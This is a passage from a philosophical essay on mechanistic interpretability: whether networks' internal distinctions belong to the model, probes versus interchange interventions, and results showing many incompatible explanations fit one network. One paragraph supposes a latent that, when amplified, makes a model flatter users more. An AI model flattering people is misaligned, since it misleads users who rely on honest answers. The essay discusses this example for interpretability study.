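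Relying on history has its own problem. Donald Davidson (1987) imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, creating an exact duplicate of a person. If content depends on evolutionary history, this Swampman has no thoughts about anything, although he talks and behaves like the original. Landau and Keren use the case to ask whether artificial systems, which did not evolve, can have content. They favour Nicholas Shea's answer in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but thinks he would acquire it as he learned from feedback and his successful ways of acting became stable. Since networks also learn, they could therefore have functions without having evolved.

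Suppose someone fills a network with random weights that happen to match those of the trained animal network exactly, and runs it without further training. On Shea's account, its states would apparently lack settled content, since no learning or feedback had given them functions. Yet it would sort every photograph exactly as the trained network does, and any intervention would have the same effect on both. A network's history may therefore be necessary for saying what its states are *about*, but its present workings are enough to determine where its divisions fall.

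### What agreement between models leaves open

Landau and Keren apply these arguments to the Platonic hypothesis, which holds that models converge on one statistical model of reality. They accept engineers' use of "representation" for any internal encoding of an input, but object to moving from that sense to the philosophical one, in which a representation is about something and can be wrong about it. Huh and colleagues measured similarity between activations, which involves only the engineering sense, but then connected their results with convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal the world's structure.

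A high alignment score between two networks does not establish what their states represent. If both networks mistake horses at dusk for dogs, they place the photographs of those horses among the dogs, so their neighbours match and their score is high. The score would be the same whether the states represented dogs, either dogs or badly lit horses, or a certain kind of outline. A high score also does not establish that the networks are right, because sharing a mistake makes them more alike.

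This is a strong objection to the claim that alignment by itself shows what models represent. It is weaker against the more modest version of the hypothesis, that models converge on the same statistical structure, which Landau and Keren accept as a possible reading. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, whose correction for chance removed part of the measured alignment, as support. The connection is loose because Gröger's group corrected for similarity that unrelated data would also produce, but the correlation with badly lit horses is real and would survive any such correction.

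Landau and Keren ask for further evidence about which internal states carry content, how those states contribute to success or failure at a task, and what causal role they play in the model's processing. They think mechanistic interpretability could supply much of this evidence, because its methods trace how later parts of a network use earlier ones.

### Real patterns

Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a way to keep the pattern objective while leaving the observer some choice. One of his examples is a picture of ten rows of ninety dots, in which blocks of ten black dots alternate with blocks of ten white ones. Random noise then changes some of the dots. A complete list of the dots takes 900 bits, one per dot. If the noise changed only nine dots, an observer could describe the stripes briefly and list the exceptions. Ten bits can specify any position among 900, so the nine exceptions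 take 90 bits. If the noise gave every dot an even chance of being black or white, no stripes would remain, and the observer could not expect to do better than the full list.

For Dennett, a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has noticed it. But two people may describe the same data differently. One might use a simple pattern with many exceptions, and the other a more complicated pattern with fewer. Both could make money by betting on what comes next. Which description is better depends on how much errors and extra detail matter to each of them, and Dennett saw no further fact about which pattern is really there.

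Williams and colleagues take a similar position on neural networks. They criticise the assumption of a "One True Decomposition", which they find in talk of "ground truth" features and of carving networks at their joints. In biology, some researchers study organs and others study cells, and neither level is the single correct one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. On this view, feature splitting may not be a defect, because controlling a model and detecting deception may require features of different sizes. Chalmers also calls himself an explanatory pluralist, meaning he expects most things to have several good explanations.

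However, Dennett's standard is too weak to identify a model's own features. Activation vectors could contain patterns that meet his standard because they shorten a researcher's description, but that don't affect the model's computation because no later layer responds to them. Williams and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that a pattern support intervention as well as prediction.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the structure is in the model. In their view, a network can handle new inputs only by exploiting regularities in its training data, and it develops internal structure as it learns to do so. They call the ideal account of that structure the model's "ur-explanation" and argue that there is only one. A researcher's explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations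 layer by layer. An explanation that only predicts the right outputs could describe a different process.

Their argument gives a good reason to expect some structure, since a network that had only memorised its examples would do badly on new ones. But it does not show that people can understand that structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the claim that people can understand it as a separate conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and think mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the conjecture is true.

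Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, tried to find out which view machine learning researchers hold. She classified three of five papers as "structural idealism" and the other two as two different positions, neither of them realism about structure. This is weak evidence, because one person coded only five papers, and most of them are general work on explanation. She defines structural idealism as the view that people impose structures on experience, but she also applies it to representations that depend on a model's design, data and training. These are different ideas, because a division that results from training may depend on the model but not on anyone who studies it.

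### Testing a distinction by changing it

The arguments about function and use suggest a practical criterion. A distinction belongs to the model if intervening on it changes later computation in the way we would predict from the distinction. The effect has to match the prediction because almost any large change to an activation vector will affect later computation somehow.

Suppose the animal network also has a label for lynx, and a researcher thinks it computes whether an animal is canine and whether it is tame, then combines the results. She runs the network on a wolf and on a cat, then replaces the part of the wolf's activation vector that she believes encodes tameness with the same part of the cat's. The altered vector should encode a tame canine, so the network should output "dog". If it outputs "cat", she has probably moved more than tameness. Researchers call this an interchange intervention,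 and they measure the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

A probe cannot replace this test. Suppose, as a simplified case, that the last layer has two neurons with activations *a* and *b*, which can be negative. The output stage returns "dog" if *a* + *b* is positive and "wolf" if it is negative. A researcher trains a probe to distinguish indoor photographs from outdoor ones, and it learns to compute *a* − *b*.

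| Photograph | Activations | Output stage: *a* + *b* | Probe: *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Dog outdoors | (1, 3) | 4 | −2 |
| Wolf indoors | (−1, −3) | −4 | 2 |
| Wolf outdoors | (−3, −1) | −4 | −2 |

The probe is right every time. But if the researcher changes the indoor dog's activations from (3, 1) to (1, 3), the probe switches to "outdoors" while *a* + *b* stays at 4, so the output doesn't change. If she changes them to (−1, −3) instead, the probe still reads "indoors", but the network's output changes to "wolf". The output stage uses the distinction between dogs and wolves but not the one between indoors and outdoors. The lighting information may still be there because an earlier layer needed it, or because training never removed it.

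A negative result of this kind applies only to the layer and outputs that the researcher tested. If engineers added a second output that described the setting, that output could use *a* − *b* without any change to the layer. The network would then be using the distinction because one of its outputs depended on it, much as Millikan's theory would suggest.

A researcher's discoveries also depend on what she can do to the model. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. The observer needs the right tool to find this difference, but it existed before she used the tool. Intervening on a network can likewise reveal a division that the network was already using.

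A successful intervention supports less than researchers often claim. Joshi and colleagues point out that changing a component may be enough to change a behaviour even if the network could produce the same behaviour by another route. A direction that makes a model more polite may combine several concepts, or work through a mechanism the model does not normally use. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

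The criterion also does not settle what a state is about. Chalmers discusses a latent that is active when a model is being sycophantic (flattering the user). Suppose amplifying this latent makes the model flatter people more. The network would then be using the difference between flattering and not flattering, but it need not represent flattery, just as a person can be a flatterer without having the concept of flattery. Chalmers therefore prefers to call such latents features and leave open which of them are concepts.

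### Several accounts that pass

The criterion would be less useful if incompatible accounts of one network could all pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one to compute exclusive-or, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. If the inputs were *canine* and *tame*, exclusive-or would be true of the wolf and the cat and false of the husky and the lynx.

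A network could compute this in several ways. It could detect wolves (canine and not tame) and cats (tame and not canine), then answer "true" for either. Or it could detect animals with at least one of the properties and animals with both, then answer "true" for those in the first group but not the second. The two methods always give the same answer, but only the first uses wolves and cats as intermediate categories.

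The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tested two algorithms with interchange interventions, which swap neuron activations between inputs. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to the network's neurons that predicted the result of every swap correctly, including some for each algorithm. They also searched for circuits, parts of the network that still gave the right answers with everything else removed. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

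The circuits are weaker evidence against the criterion than the 159 matches. A circuit can pass its test by giving the right answers alone, even if the complete network normally uses other parts to produce them. The matches passed a test based on interventions, which is much closer to what the criterion requires.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. When the researchers trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of accounts fell as they added functions, up to about four, probably because the network had to use its neurons more efficiently. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem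 to disappear should explain why.

These results are awkward for the pluralism of Williams and colleagues, whose examples mostly involve researchers with different aims. Accounts of a body's organs and of its cells can both be true. But Méloux and colleagues kept the aim and the type of explanation fixed and still found accounts that contradicted one another. They suggest that this may not matter if an explanation only has to predict and control a network. The contradictions do matter to someone who wants to know whether the network has a category for wolves.

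Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that the problem is worse if researchers can transform the activations freely before making a swap. Researchers often apply a reversible transformation, called an alignment map, swap some of the resulting numbers between two inputs, and then reverse the transformation. Most use linear maps, which amount to choosing new directions. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under a few assumptions and with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task.

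The theorem's main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activation vectors, and that at every layer some activation vector leads to each possible answer. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore identify the input from its activation vector, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and select a vector that produces the required answer, so the map itself can perform all the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The theorem also assumes a countable set of inputs, which covers text and digital images, and a network with enough room for the algorithm's steps.

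The word "lusky" shows how this can happen. Let *c* be 1 for a canine and −1 otherwise, and let *t* be 1 for a tame animal and −1 otherwise. Suppose that the network encodes *c* and *t* separately. An animal is lusky when *c* × *t* is 1. A researcher who believes that the network uses *canine* and *lusky* can choose the map that turns (*c*, *t*) into (*c*, *c* × *t*):

| | Network: (*c*, *t*) | After the map: (canine, lusky) |
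|---|---|---|
| Husky | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Wolf | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Cat | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Lynx | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

She now gives the wolf the lynx's value for *lusky*. The result is (1, 1), which the map converts back into the network's code for a tame canine, so the network outputs "dog". Her hypothesis predicts this output for a lusky canine, and every other swap also gives the predicted output. A linear map could not have separated *lusky* from the other two properties, for the same reason that a linear probe could not read the colour of an Othello disc. The intervention test therefore favours *tame* over *lusky* only if the map is restricted in some way.

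Sutter and colleagues found that flexible maps can match an algorithm to networks that have learned nothing. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". Their algorithm works out the order of the names, then chooses one. With a flexible map, language models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100 per cent of swaps. So a perfect score with such a map does not show that a network uses the algorithm, or even that it can perform the task.

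They conclude that researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. The network's structure may offer a partial answer. A later layer usually starts by computing weighted sums of its inputs, so it can read a distinction along a single direction in one step, but it would need further computation to work out *lusky*. This is a reason, independent of the researcher's taste, to prefer simple maps. But some networks seem to encode some properties nonlinearly, and a rule that allowed only linear maps would miss them.

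The researchers' measurements suggest that simple maps detect something that training produces. They followed a 410-million-parameter language model from its random starting weights to the end of training. The most flexible map gave nearly perfect scores throughout. Simpler maps succeeded only later, and a linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's ability to do the task. Researchers can therefore test the same map on a trained network and an untrained copy. If it works equally well on both, the map itself probably supplied the distinction.

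This also affects the standard Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose. To check that an explanation's steps match a model's activations, a researcher needs a way to translate one into the other. If she can choose any translation, almost any explanation will match. The claim that a model has a unique explanation therefore holds only if the allowed translations are limited too.

### Who supplies the purpose?

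James's thinkers had purposes of their own, whereas a network's standard of success comes from an objective that people chose. If a state's function determines its content, and training gives a network's states their functions, then human purposes may help shape every feature in the network, including those that match no human category.

But people can choose an objective without choosing the categories that serve it. A breeder who keeps breeding from his fastest dogs may, after many generations, have dogs with larger hearts. He may know nothing about hearts, and he would have accepted longer legs if they had made the dogs equally fast. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly describe neural networks as grown rather than built, because researchers set up the training but do not design the method the network learns.

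For example, the trainers of the network that learned to add by rotation chose the sums and the correct answers, but they discovered the rotations only when they examined the trained network. The objective did not require rotations either. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023), whom Williams and colleagues cite on the variety of possible algorithms, found that networks trained on the same kind of addition can learn a noticeably different method. People chose the task in both cases, so that choice alone cannot explain why the networks used different intermediate quantities.

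How much a training objective shapes a model's categories depends on what the objective specifies. Someone who trains a classifier with the labels "dog" and "wolf" chooses two categories, at least for the output. AlphaZero's trainers specified only the rules of chess and the goal of winning, and training determined which positions the model treated alike. A language model's objective also specifies no categories, so human categories enter mainly through the training text.

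People's purposes can also differ from the objective they specify. If a developer had collected the rigged wolf photographs by accident, the snow feature would have a function she did not intend and would reject if she knew about it. Her purpose would explain why the network has an output called "wolf", but the network would group a husky in snow with the wolves because of the photographs.

Researchers could measure how much the choice of objective affects a network's categories. They could train several networks with the same objective and data but different seeds and designs, then train others on the same data with different objectives. They could then intervene on each network, using equally simple maps, to find which distinctions it uses. If networks with the same objective differed from one another as much as from the rest, the choice of objective would explain little about their categories.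 If they shared distinctions that the other networks lacked, people would have influenced those categories by choosing the objective, even if nobody had a word for them.
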